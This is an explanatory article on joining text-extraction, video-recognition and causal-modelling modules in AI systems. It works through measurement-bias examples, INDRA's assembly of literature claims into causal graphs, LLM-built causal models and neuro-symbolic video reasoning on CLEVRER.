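# Combining text, video and causal-modelling modules in one AI system: methods, interactions and risks

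## What the modules do and how they are joined

Many AI systems combine *modules*, which are parts that different people built or trained for different tasks and that pass their output to one another. One module may extract meaning from text, another may recognise objects and events in video, and a third may model what causes what. The form in which a module passes on its output is the *interface*, which can be a list of labels, a sentence, a graph or a vector of numbers. A road authority, for example, has written incident reports and roadside camera footage, and wants to know how closing a road affects traffic. Neither source is enough to answer this alone, so the authority's engineers join all three modules. The combined system may have abilities that no single module has, but it may also give wrong answers even when every module does its own task correctly.

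The modules come from research communities that have had little to do with one another for decades. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (Wolff, 2021) quotes Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, in which vision, language processing and other subfields broke off "to pursue singular goals in solitary splendor". Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, dated the split from the 1970s and doubted that work done within the fragments would combine into one human-like system. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, complained that the split left no place for studying how coupled components interact. Microsoft Research took up the problem under the name "integrative AI", meaning systems that combine vision, speech, learning and control and act in the open world. In the panel discussion *Integrative AI*, Rich, Bohus and colleagues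 described the science of building such systems as "very much in its infancy". *Platform for Situated Intelligence* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2021) reports that error rates in object detection fell from about 50% in 2010 to about 13% in 2020, but that progress on combined systems had been slow.

### Three kinds of module

A text extraction module takes sentences and returns entities, events and relations. From "Harbour Bridge will close on Tuesday from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. for resurfacing", it might return an entity (the bridge), an event (a closure, with a date) and a relation (resurfacing is the reason for the closure). The output includes only details that the module's designers created fields for. If there is a field for the date but none for the hours, the output omits the hours, however accurate the module is.

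For each video frame, the recognition module returns boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. It then links boxes across frames into tracks, so that a truck that appears in two hundred frames counts once. It may also attach action labels such as "turning" to stretches of time. The module's "truck count" is the number of tracks with the label "truck" and a score above some threshold, which is usually close to the number of trucks that drove past but can differ from it.

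A causal modelling module takes variables and returns a graph or a set of equations that can be used to compute what would happen if something were changed. The usual formal version is Judea Pearl's structural causal model, which *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* sets out. The model has a set U of variables from outside the model, a set V of variables inside it, a probability distribution over U, and one equation for each inside variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ are the direct causes of vᵢ and uᵢ is a random disturbance. In the graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

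### Observing and intervening

A small graph shows why the system needs a causal module. Ice on the road leads a council to spread salt (ice → salting) and also causes collisions (ice → collisions), while salt reduces collisions (salting → collisions).

Suppose ice forms on 20% of days, and the council salts on 80% of icy days and 5% of dry ones. An icy day has 10 collisions without salt and 6 with it, while a dry day has 2 either way. Salted days then average 5.2 collisions and unsalted days 2.4, which makes salt appear to cause crashes, because four in five salted days were icy. This comparison uses the observational quantity P(Y | X = x), the distribution of collisions on days when salting had the value x.

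The council wants P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of collisions if it set salting to x regardless of the weather. Intervening removes the arrow that points into salting and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl calls this step surgery, and *Causality, mediation and time* illustrates it on a graph of the same shape. With ice back at its natural 20%, salting every day gives 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 collisions a day and never salting gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so salting prevents 0.8 collisions a day.

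Turning the observational comparison into a causal one required the graph and a record of ice. The alternative is an experiment in which the council decides by coin toss whether to salt. Ice would then be equally common on salted and unsalted days, and the plain difference in averages would measure the effect of salting. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives the general argument that randomisation balances whatever else might affect the outcome. Without randomisation, the analyst must measure the common causes, and in an assembled system those measurements come from other modules. If a camera module often mistakes wet road for ice, the correction for ice will be faulty too.

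### Four ways of joining modules

The most common arrangement is probably still the fixed *pipeline*, in which modules run in sequence and each takes the previous one's output as its input. Bohus and colleagues illustrate their platform with a robot in a noisy building lobby that has to detect when somebody is speaking to it. A microphone feeds a voice detector and a camera feeds a mouth-shape detector. A fusion module then registers speech only when there is a voice and somebody's mouth is open. The voice detector outputs only true/false values, which leave out the sound's loudness and direction and the certainty of the detection. A clear voice and a borderline one both arrive as "true". Anyone who reads the code can see this loss from the stream's type, and the platform can store every stream on disk for inspection. But information in a fixed pipeline flows only one way, so a later module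 cannot make an earlier one re-examine its input.

Modules can instead write to a shared store of facts, which the older AI literature calls a blackboard. The text module writes that Harbour Bridge closed on 14 March, the video module writes a count for the same date, and the causal module reads both. Modules no longer need to run in a set order. However, the entries leave out the sentence or frames they came from, the readings that the module rejected, and often its confidence. A shared store also requires *grounding*, which means tying a word, a detected object or a graph node to one agreed entity. Unless "the harbour crossing" in a report and the field of view of camera 12 are tied to the same bridge, the store will have separate entries for two bridges, and no query will connect the closure with the count.

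A more recent method uses a language model to coordinate the other modules. The language model receives a question, calls a detector or a causal estimator, receives the result as text and continues from there. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) class the interfaces in such systems as informal strings. They note that frameworks such as LangChain and DSPy divide the work into steps and expose the intermediate states, but that the rules about what a step may receive or return usually stay in prompt templates and ad hoc checks. The language model therefore loses any information that the tool's reply omits. For example, thousands of scored detections may come back as "about 60 trucks", with no threshold, hours or error rate, and the language model then uses that figure as if it were a measurement.

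In the fourth arrangement nobody writes the interface down, because training produces it. *End-to-end training* adjusts all parts together so that the final output improves, instead of training each part on its own target. Vision-language models, which take an image and a text and produce text, come near to this. In the notation of Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, such a model computes

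VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ))).

The vision encoder ψ turns the image x into a grid of vectors, one per patch. The connector CONN, a smaller network, maps these into the vector space of the language model LM. FLAT places them in one sequence with the encoded text φ(σ), which LM then continues. Designers differ in how many of these parts they train together. In LLaVA, one of three models that Li and colleagues examined, the vision encoder was frozen while the connector was trained. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL continued training the encoder as well.

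A connector can discard information by shortening the sequence. The one in Idefics2 turns 576 patch vectors into 64, and the one in Qwen2.5-VL turns 576 into 144. LLaVA's keeps all 576, but the number of vectors does not show how much information survives. Li and colleagues therefore listed each image's nearest neighbours among the other images before and after the connector and measured how far the two lists overlapped. For LLaVA the overlap never exceeded 61.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of the neighbour ranking. These changes did not always make retrieval worse. On a set of bird photographs, recall within the top five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

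Their other test reveals more about what is lost. They trained a network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the connector's output, and the regions it reconstructed badly predicted where the models struggled with questions about images. When LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photograph, it answered "18", and several of the patches that held the answer were among the worst reconstructed. An engineer knows beforehand what a true/false stream will leave out, but has to run an experiment to find out what a learned connector loses.

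Joint training also makes the system harder to maintain. Schuler and colleagues point out that changing one part of a jointly trained model shifts the inputs of the parts after it and may invalidate what those parts learned. *Component entanglement* is dependence between modules so close that nobody can trace a fault in the final output to one of them.

### What a unified design settles

All four methods define how data moves, but not what it means. A *unified design* defines the meaning. It is a plan for the whole system that specifies what each module must supply, what it may assume, and how to settle conflicts between modules. For example, if a report lists the bridge as closed but the camera shows traffic on it, the plan determines which module's output to use or requires a person to check.

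Its absence is easy to recognise. One team trained the detector to monitor daytime congestion, another wrote the text module to index news, and a third took the causal software from epidemiology. Each team tested its module against its own target. The modules exchange variables called "trucks" and "closed", but no document specifies whether "trucks" means vehicles that passed or vehicles detected, or whether "closed" means all day. Technical differences add to the problem. Bohus and colleagues list components that deliver data at different rates and with different delays. Of these components, some are hand-written and predictable, while others are learned and produce random variation that spreads through the rest of the system in non-linear ways.

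Schuler and colleagues propose a checkpoint, which they call a symbolic seam, at every point where data passes between modules. Each seam declares the fields, types and ranges allowed through, checks the data against a versioned set of rules and records the result. For a learned module, the declaration can include statistical properties, such as limits on how far its confidence scores may differ from its actual accuracy. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical office assistant and concede that practical tooling remains an open challenge. They also note that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee the reasoning that follows.

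### A worked example: trucks on a bridge

Text reports give the dates when a bridge closes for daytime repairs. A detector counts trucks in camera footage, and a causal model estimates how a closure affects the number that cross each day. The actual number is 100 every day, but on closure days the trucks wait and cross at night, when the detector performs worse.

| | Ordinary day | Closure day |
|---|---|---|
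| Trucks that cross | 100 | 100 |
| When they cross | By day | At night |
| Share that the detector finds | 95% | 60% |
| Trucks in the system's count | 95 | 60 |

The system reports that a closure costs 60 − 95 = −35 trucks a day. No such loss occurred.

The text module returned the right dates. The detector performed at its known rates for day and night; 60% is poor, but its makers built it for daytime and never promised more. Suppose the authority draws the closure dates by lot, so that neither weather nor season differs between closed and open days. The causal model's estimate, the difference in average counts, is then correct for the effect on whatever the counts measure. Every module worked as intended. Software engineers call unplanned behaviour that arises from combining working modules a *feature interaction*.

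The algebra shows where the 35 comes from. Let N₁ and N₀ be the true numbers of trucks on closed and open days, and r₁ and r₀ the shares that the detector finds. The reported effect is

r₁N₁ − r₀N₀ = r₁(N₁ − N₀) + (r₁ − r₀)N₀.

The first term is the real effect, scaled down by missed trucks, and here it is zero. The second is (0.60 − 0.95) × 100 = −35. It depends on the gap between the two detection rates, so more days of footage will make the wrong answer look more certain without shrinking the error. This is a *treatment effect bias*, an error in an estimated causal effect that comes from using a model's predictions in place of true outcomes.

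Epidemiologists know this kind of error well. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Invited Commentary*, sort measurement errors into four types, according to whether the errors in exposure and outcome depend on each other and whether they are "differential". The truck error is differential because the exposure changes how well the outcome is measured. The closure changes the hour of crossing, which changes the detection rate and therefore the count. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, gives a historical parallel, in which belief in powerful gods leads a society's record keepers to exaggerate its complexity. Comparing the records would then show an apparent effect of belief on complexity even if there were none.

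Improving the detector may not help. Raising its daytime rate from 95% to 100% without changing the night rate increases the false loss from 35 trucks to 40, while lowering the daytime rate to 60% eliminates the false loss. This is a *non-monotonic error*, in which correcting one module makes the whole system's output worse. Researchers who repaired an image-captioning system module by module found the same effect in practice.

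Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem too. If the bridge closes one day in ten, the detector finds 91.5% of trucks overall, so an interface check requiring 90% would pass the data. Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects the error, since 95 ÷ 0.95 and 60 ÷ 0.60 both give 100. But this correction needs the hour of each crossing and the detection rate for that hour, and the interface carried only one total per day. The text module had also dropped the closure hours. To ask for these details, somebody had to know that the detection rate must either be the same on closed and open days or be known for each. That requirement follows from the causal question, and the team that built the detector had never been given it.

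## Systems that turn text into causal models

In the bridge example, the text module supplied only the dates of closures, and people decided what might cause what. Other systems build the causal graph from text. If a report states that drought reduces harvests, the system adds an arrow from drought to harvests, and after enough reports it has a large graph.

Molecular biology is a good testing ground because its papers contain many short claims about which protein changes which. Curators copy these claims into databases by hand and cannot keep up. The makers of Pathway Commons, which combines 22 such databases, estimate that it covers only 1–3% of the available literature. Software called INDRA (the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler) automates this work. Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, ran it on 567,507 articles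 about human genes and checked a sample of the results by hand.

### One claim on its way through INDRA

"MEK phosphorylates ERK" means that a MEK protein attaches a phosphate group to an ERK protein, a common way for cells to pass on signals. MEK and ERK are protein families. Some papers name only the families, while others name specific members, such as MEK1 and ERK2, and the position where the phosphate attaches, such as 185.

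Six programs, called readers, search the articles for claims. Different groups built them, using different grammars and dictionaries. Reach, Sparser and MedScan covered the whole collection, but they had only the abstract for two thirds of the articles. TRIPS processed 42,158 abstracts, RLIMS-P extracts only phosphorylation, and ISI/AMR contributed results for fewer than 2,000 articles.

INDRA converts the readers' output into a common format called a Statement. The MEK claim becomes a record of type "phosphorylation", with MEK as the enzyme, ERK as the target and a field for the position, which stays empty if the paper does not give one. Each record keeps its *mentions*, which include the source sentence, the article and the reader that extracted the claim. Anyone who doubts an arrow in the finished graph can therefore look up the sentence behind it. The readers produced about 5.9 million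 raw statements, and existing databases brought the total to about 6.7 million.

The next step removes sentences that only raise a hypothesis ("we tested whether...") and grounds the names by giving each one an identifier. "MEK1" and "MAP2K1" must receive the same identifier, because MAP2K1 is the gene for MEK1, while "MEK" must receive the identifier of the family. Abbreviations are harder to ground because they can have several meanings. "ER" can mean endoplasmic reticulum, estrogen receptor or emergency room, yet Reach and Sparser give it the same meaning everywhere. INDRA corrects such cases with a hand-made table of frequent mistakes and with trained models that use the surrounding text. It then dropped the 38% of statements that still contained a name without an identifier, often a general word such as "expression" or "growth". It also dropped statements that did not concern human genes,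 which left about 2.9 million.

INDRA then merges statements that match exactly and pools their mentions. This reduced the collection to about 900,000 unique statements. Of these, 63% had only one mention, while "TP53 binds MDM2" had 2,494.

When one statement adds detail to another, INDRA keeps both and records that the more detailed one refines the other. For example, "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at position 185" refines "MEK phosphorylates ERK". Mentions of the detailed statement then count as evidence for the general one, but not the other way round. A modeller can keep only the most detailed version that has enough support, so that the same reaction does not appear twice.

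Human curators create overlaps too. Pathway Commons has at least eight versions of the reaction in which MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2. Some curators entered two phosphate positions as a single step, while others entered one position or did not specify any. Some recorded that MEK1 carries two phosphates, one recorded three, and most recorded none. One version also includes another protein and the molecules that supply the phosphate. The versions differ mostly in what the curators chose to write down, and each could be a fair record of its source. The databases lacked a shared rule about how much detail an entry must contain, which a unified design would set.

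### Reading errors and belief scores

Two of the paper's authors, both biomedical scientists, checked 1,800 statements against the source sentences. They counted a mention as correct if the sentence, in the context of its article, supported the statement. The table gives how many of the checked statements were correct, for statements with one mention and with ten mentions from a given reader.

| Reader | One mention | Ten mentions |
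|---|---|---|
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Sparser | 9 of 25 (36%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |

Some of these samples are tiny, but the first column matters most because most statements in the full collection have a single mention. About 73% of all checked statements were correct. The full collection is probably less accurate, because the authors deliberately sampled many statements with several mentions. Statements from a single reader made up 35% of the sample but 81% of the collection.

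Repetition helps only up to a point. Sparser extracted "MAOA binds MAOB" from ten different publications and was wrong every time. The publications described a statistical association between the two, and Sparser took "association" to mean physical binding. INDRA's *belief score*, its estimate of the probability that a statement is correct, therefore allows for two kinds of error. If r is the chance of a random slip and s is the chance of a systematic error that affects every mention, then a statement with k mentions from one reader is wrong with probability

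s + (1 − s)rᵏ.

Suppose r is 0.3 and s is 0.05. One mention gives a 33.5% chance of error. Ten mentions remove nearly all of the random error, but the total chance of error never falls below 5%, however many more mentions the reader finds.

Only 19% of the statements had mentions from two or more readers, so each reader added a good deal that the others missed. A second reader could also catch the systematic errors of the first. Statements from Reach became more reliable with more mentions mainly when another reader had found them too. When only Reach had found a statement, a second mention helped, but further ones made little difference. If Reach extracts a claim from many sentences and no other reader finds it, Reach has probably repeated the same mistake.

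When several readers extract the same statement, INDRA multiplies their error probabilities together. With the numbers above, two readers with ten mentions each would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. This assumes that readers fail independently, but Bachman and colleagues found that they do not. Four readers identified "TPP1" as the gene of that name in a text that used it as another name for the gene ACD. Three extracted a phosphorylation from a sentence reporting failed attempts to find it. Four misclassified a protein binding to DNA as binding between proteins. When readers share an error, their agreement raises the belief score of a false statement.

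A classifier that the authors trained on the hand-checked statements did better than the formula once it also had features such as sentence length and the word "promoter", which often marks binding to DNA. They used it to compare INDRA's statements about protein binding with BioGRID, a hand-curated database. About 26,000 of the protein pairs were already in BioGRID and 101,000 were not. The classifier's scores imply that at least 28,600 of the absent pairs were correct, which would enlarge BioGRID by 6%. Counting the 26,000 as correct too, about 54,600 of the 127,000 pairs were correct, or 43%. The collection would therefore have more wrong arrows for binding than right ones if used without a threshold. Among absent pairs with scores above 0.9, the authors expected about six in seven to be correct.

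### From statements to a running model

INDRA can turn its statements into a graph or into equations. In the simplest chemical equation for the MEK claim, ERK gains phosphate at the rate k × [MEK] × [ERK], where the brackets stand for concentrations. The sentence gives the form of this equation, but not the value of k or how ERK loses the phosphate again. Bachman and colleagues concede that, because of such gaps, simulations over time still generally need manual work.

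An earlier test showed that a text can leave out mechanisms a model needs. Haggerty and Purvis (2017), in *Natural language processing*, describe how INDRA's developers modelled p53, a protein whose activity oscillates after DNA damage. The developers took phrases such as "Active p53 activates Mdm2" from a paper, and INDRA turned them into equations. The equations ran, but p53 did not oscillate in the simulation. The developers had to add the inhibiting effects of two other proteins, which were well known but omitted from the paper's diagram for clarity. They also had to replace "ATM phosphorylates itself", which gave the wrong behaviour, with "active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule". They could find these faults because they knew from experiments how p53 behaves, but no such check is available when a model is meant to predict something new.

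Joining correct statements into chains can also produce false paths. If A affects B in one kind of cell and B affects C in another, the graph contains a path from A to C that exists in neither. Bachman and colleagues therefore did not treat paths of several arrows as explanations. Even a single arrow can depend on context. The cancer-causing form of the protein BRAF increases production of the protein MITF, while the normal form in pigment cells reduces it. INDRA can record which form a sentence refers to, but a graph with one node for BRAF would contain two opposite arrows to MITF. Bachman and colleagues list such conflicts as unsolved. Theorists have worked out formal conditions under which causal models can be merged.

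### Asserted and established causes

A belief score measures whether the text makes the claim, not whether the claim is true. An *asserted cause* is one that somebody has stated, and an *established cause* is one backed by evidence about what happens when the cause changes, from an experiment or from data with suitable corrections.

A claim can have a high belief score and still be false, as the road-salt example shows. Suppose a hundred councils leave ice out of the comparison and report that salting causes collisions. A system that read every report perfectly would extract this claim a hundred times and give it a belief score close to 1, although salting in fact prevents collisions. More reports would not help, because they would all contain the same mistake. The reports are good evidence only that councils hold this view.

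To go further, the system needs evidence from outside the text. Bachman and colleagues used the Cancer Dependency Map, a set of experiments that disable genes one at a time in more than 700 cancer cell lines. Genes whose loss has similar effects across many lines often work together. INDRA's full network contained links that could explain 22% of the most strongly correlated gene pairs, against 11% for a network built from databases alone, so the text did add links relevant to experimental results. Across all 345,077 significantly correlated pairs, INDRA, BioGRID and a further pathway database together could explain only 6.2%. These links are only candidate explanations, and a correlation between two genes does not show which one acts on the other.

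The experiments could also help where the papers disagreed. Some papers report that the protein GRB10 activates IRS2 when the two bind, and others that it inhibits IRS2. Counting mentions of each claim cannot settle which is right. In the cell lines, losing one gene tended to have the opposite effect to losing the other, which favours inhibition, at least for cell survival.

### A forecast from one sentence

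DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, applied this approach to social questions in its World Modelers programme. *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the programme, combines three systems to model food insecurity. Eidos extracts causal claims from reports, INDRA merges them, and Delphi turns the result into a forecasting model. Analysts otherwise spend months building each such model by hand.

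The pipeline's worked example is a sentence stating that "significantly increased conflict seen in South Sudan forced many families to flee". Eidos finds "forced", which is on its list of words that signal causation, takes the conflict as the cause and the families' flight as the effect, and attaches the place and date. It then grounds each phrase by picking the entry in a fixed taxonomy with the nearest word vector, here "conflict" and "human migration". INDRA combines the claim with matching claims from other documents and gives it a belief score.

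Delphi then has to estimate how much migration changes when conflict changes, but the sentence gives no number, only the word "significantly". Crowd workers in an earlier study had rated such words numerically. Delphi builds a probability distribution from their ratings and uses it for the coefficient in a system of linear differential equations. This assumes that such a word implies the same size of effect in South Sudan as it did for the crowd workers, and that twice as much conflict produces twice as much change in migration. The forecast's uncertainty band comes from the spread of the ratings, so if the raters had agreed closely on what "significantly" means, the band would be narrow even if nobody knew how conflict affects migration in South Sudan.

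A further assumption is that Delphi's indicators measure the concepts in the text. "Conflict" and "human migration" are abstract, so Delphi replaces each with an indicator for which data exist, again chosen by word similarity. For migration it selected the World Bank's net migration, defined as arrivals minus departures. Families who flee abroad lower this figure, and families who flee within the country do not change it. Delphi nevertheless forecasts that conflict will raise net migration, because the source sentence says that conflict increases migration. This is the same problem as in the truck example, here caused by an indicator whose name resembles the concept but which measures something different.

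The evaluation was qualitative. MITRE, a separate organisation in the programme, examined a larger model with about 20 variables. Its evaluators liked being able to trace each arrow back to its source, and they found the direction of the forecast plausible given the input sentences. They criticised how opaquely Delphi set its starting values and noted that some of the readers' uncertainty was not passed on to the model. A quantitative test, in which the model would "forecast" past events, was still in development. The demonstration shows that the interfaces fit together well enough to turn a sentence into a forecast, but it provides no evidence that the forecast is right or that the stated cause is real.

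### Claims from a language model

Later systems replace the hand-written rules and specialised readers of INDRA and Eidos with language models. DEMOCRITUS, which Mahadevan (2025) presents in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, does not need documents. A language model lists subtopics of a field, writes causal questions about each one and then writes statements that answer them. The system extracts triples of cause, relation and effect from these statements and joins them into a graph. Another neural network arranges the graph as a map, and the last module stores it. A run on economics with 7,004 topics took about 16 hours on one desktop computer, nearly all of it spent running the language model.

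The graph is much less connected than the maps suggest. For biology, it had 36,720 variables but only 21,621 arrows, and the largest connected part contained 153 variables. Since each arrow can join at most two separate parts, there must be at least 15,099 parts, with fewer than three variables each on average. Missing grounding is a likelier reason for this than a division into subfields such as genetics and botany, to which Mahadevan relates the parts, because biology does not have 15,000 subfields. DEMOCRITUS makes every distinct phrase a separate variable, so in the paper's example "price of gold rises" and "higher gold prices" are two variables. The map may place them close together, but no path in the graph runs through both.

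Repetition is also weaker evidence in DEMOCRITUS than in INDRA. DEMOCRITUS treats a variable with many arrows as widely supported, but its statements all come from one language model, so a false claim learned in training could appear repeatedly. Repeated mentions in INDRA can at least come from different research groups.

Mahadevan acknowledges most of this. He calls the output a space of hypotheses, warns that false claims may look coherent once the map has organised them, and reports no check against numerical data. In one comparison, the second neural network turned a shapeless cloud of variables into clear clusters, but this result concerns only the layout. He describes the graphs in one passage as robust to modest noise and repeated runs, but the tests that would show this, including one that adds false claims on purpose, appear later in the paper as plans.

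### Why PROMETHEUS keeps many local models

*PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) works from documents, but instead of building a single graph, it sorts claims into contexts, such as a topic, a species or a period, and builds a separate small model for each. A summary such as "warming reduces fish populations" omits the species, the place, the temperature range and the method of measurement, and the claim may fail when any of these changes. With BRAF and MITF, merging the two contexts would produce either a contradiction or an average that is true of neither.

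Each local model is a table. A row stands for what a text has already described, a column for a possible continuation, such as food shortage leading to lower heat tolerance in larvae, and the cell for how strongly the documents in that context support the continuation. The basic estimate is

(n + αp₀) / (N + α),

where N counts the cases comparable to the row, n counts those in which the continuation follows, p₀ is its frequency in a wider body of text and α sets how much weight p₀ receives. PROMETHEUS then compares the cells that two tables share. If the differences are small and the support is sufficient, it may combine the tables. Otherwise it keeps them apart and records the disagreement with the source passages, so that a researcher can find out whether the cause is a real difference between species, a difference in measurement or a mistake. Mahadevan borrows the idea from sheaf theory,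 the branch of mathematics that studies when local pieces of information fit together into a global one.

He tried PROMETHEUS on a request for ten recent studies of warming oceans and fish. It extracted 3,065 claims from 11 documents and built 199 local models, for about $1.24 in language-model fees. Some of the documents were off topic, but PROMETHEUS kept claims about maternal health and Antarctic politics in separate contexts, where they could not distort the claims about fish as they could in a single graph.

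The checks on fit are less convincing. In this run PROMETHEUS compared each local model only with the model of the whole collection, not with other local models. Of the 198 comparisons, 160 passed a cell-by-cell test, but two local models that contradict each other could both be close enough to the overall model to pass. The measured gaps also seem to depend mostly on the size of the table. In Mahadevan's printed examples, the average gap is almost exactly one divided by the number of columns: 0.0219 for 45 columns, 0.0260 for 38 and 0.0330 for 30. Each row of probabilities sums to one, so a small table has larger entries than the overall table, whether or not the claims agree.

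Grounding causes trouble here as well. A second run, on the GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, asked whether the drugs change the risk of paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving. The results list this relation three times under slightly different names. PROMETHEUS merged the evidence in one case, reporting a protective effect, and did not merge it in the other two. In one of those two, the reason was that some texts had "affects" where others had "reduces". "Reduces" is more specific than "affects" but does not conflict with it, and INDRA's refinement step is designed to handle such differences.

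The figures for these runs describe the system's output, such as the number of claims and the share of tables that fit. They do not include a check of extracted claims against the sentences they came from, like the one used to measure INDRA's error rates. Mahadevan proposes judging PROMETHEUS as a research aid, by its coverage, the quality of its source links, how long experts take to navigate it and the consistency of repeated runs. He also notes that asking the model what would happen under an intervention does not automatically yield a causal effect in Pearl's sense. Mahadevan (2026), *ODYSSEY*, describes a successor that uses PROMETHEUS as one component and another to attach grounds and possible objections to each claim.

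Four other case studies in *PROMETHEUS* come closer to establishing causes, because the original papers came with data, simulation results or code. One uses a well-known study of protein signalling in which experimenters disturbed cells and measured how individual cells responded. PROMETHEUS worked out the effect of a change from those measurements, then rebuilt its local models around the result.

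## Systems that add video to text and causal reasoning

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) presents a test of causal questions about video, built with a physics simulation so that the answers are known. Removing one object, running the simulation again and comparing the results shows what that object caused. Researchers cannot directly check what the conflict in South Sudan caused in this way, because they cannot rerun the country's recent history without it.

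CLEVRER consists of 20,000 five-second videos and about 305,000 program-generated questions about them. In the videos, simulated cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a tabletop and collide. Descriptive questions ask what happened, for example how many metal objects are moving when the video ends. Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision. Predictive questions ask what happens next, and their answers come from running the simulation two seconds past the end of the video. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects.

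Yi and colleagues deliberately made recognition easy. The objects come in three shapes, two materials and eight colours, and no two objects in a video match in all three respects, so "the red metal cube" can refer to only one object. This removes most of the grounding problem. Even so, the networks they first tried did badly on the causal questions. The best correctly answered 86.4% of the descriptive questions but only 25.1% of the counterfactual ones, where guessing gives 10.3%.

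### One question on its way through NS-DR

Yi and colleagues then built NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning), a solver made of four modules. One of their sample questions is "Which event will happen if the rubber sphere is removed?", and one of the possible answers is "The cube collides with the metal sphere".

The *video parser* is an object detector that outlines every object in a frame and labels it, for example as a "grey rubber sphere". NS-DR keeps only detections with a confidence score above 0.9 and objects that appear with the same label in more than ten frames.

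The *dynamics predictor* is a learned substitute for the physics engine. It represents the scene as a graph with a node for each object and an edge for each relation between two objects. Each node stores the object's recent positions and small image patches showing the object. At each step, the nodes exchange information along the edges, and the predictor computes each object's next position and which pairs will collide. To remove the rubber sphere, NS-DR deletes its node and edges, and the predictor computes a new history from the remaining objects. This resembles Pearl's surgery on a causal graph, except that it removes a whole object instead of the arrows into one variable.

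The *question parser* translates the question into a short program. The program starts with the list of all objects, selects the rubber ones, then the sphere among them, and retrieves the events that would happen without it. A second network translates the option into a program that picks out a collision between the cube and the metal sphere.

The *program executor*, a set of ordinary Python functions, runs both programs on the dynamics predictor's output. If the new history includes the collision named in the option, the answer is yes.

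The modules fit together because "metal", "sphere" and "collision" mean the same thing in the parser's labels, the predictor's events and the programs. The executor uses non-differentiable operations, so training cannot trace a wrong answer back through it to adjust the other modules (*Neuro-Symbolic AI*, 2021). Each learned module therefore needs its own training targets. Yi and colleagues used 4,000 frames with outlined and labelled objects and 1,000 questions paired with finished programs, and they concede that such labels are hard to get for real video.

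### Where NS-DR loses accuracy

All questions except the descriptive ones are multiple choice, with two options for predictive questions and up to four for the others. More than one option can be correct, and a solver gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly.

| Question type | Single options correct | Whole questions correct | Whole questions by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
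| Descriptive | (one-word answers) | 88.1% | 29.2% |
| Explanatory | 87.6% | 79.6% | 8.1% |
| Predictive | 82.9% | 68.7% | 25.5% |
| Counterfactual | 74.1% | 42.2% | 10.3% |

Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the scoring, which counts a question as right only if every option is judged correctly. If NS-DR judges each predictive option correctly 82.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get 0.829² = 68.7% of the two-option questions right, which matches its actual score. For a counterfactual question with three options, the same calculation gives 0.741³, or about 41%.

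But accuracy on single options also falls, from 87.6% to 74.1%, and guessing would give 50%. Explanatory questions are about collisions shown in the video. For predictive questions, the system must predict two more seconds of motion, and for counterfactual ones it must work out how the scene would have unfolded differently. A small error in an object's direction changes where it strikes the next one, so the error grows with each collision. Yi and colleagues blame the dynamics predictor, which they found weak over long periods.

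A variant of NS-DR supports this. It infers collisions from sudden changes in velocity instead of using those the predictor outputs. With this change, the score on predictive questions fell from 68.7% to 54.1%, while the counterfactual score hardly changed (42.0%). If the predicted paths are wrong, how the system detects collisions matters little. A more direct test would give the executor the true paths from the simulator and count the errors that remain.

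NS-DR gets 12% of descriptive questions wrong even though they need no forecast, so some of its errors must come from recognising objects and collisions or from translating the question, rather than from the predictor. The modules are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. Yi and colleagues trained the dynamics predictor on the video parser's detections of objects rather than on their true positions. The predictor could therefore adapt to the peculiarities of that parser's output, and replacing the parser with a more accurate one would give the predictor a kind of input it was not trained on.

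### A network without the hand-made division

Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, dropped most of this structure. Their system, Aloe, has no question programs, executor or separate physics module. A segmentation network splits each frame into objects and turns each object into a vector. A single transformer (the type of network behind language models) then processes the vectors from all the sampled frames together with the words of the question, so it can relate any object to any word and to any other object in any frame. During training, Ding and colleagues also hid one object per frame and had the transformer reconstruct it from the rest, which encourages it to learn how objects move.

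The table compares whole-question accuracy, in per cent. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) describes DCL, whose design is between the two. It keeps the programs but uses end-to-end training for the concepts they refer to.

| Question type | NS-DR | DCL | Aloe | Aloe without the hidden-object task | Aloe with image regions in place of objects |
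|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 88.1 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| Explanatory | 79.6 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Predictive | 68.7 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 58.3 |
| Counterfactual | 42.2 | 46.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 32.4 |

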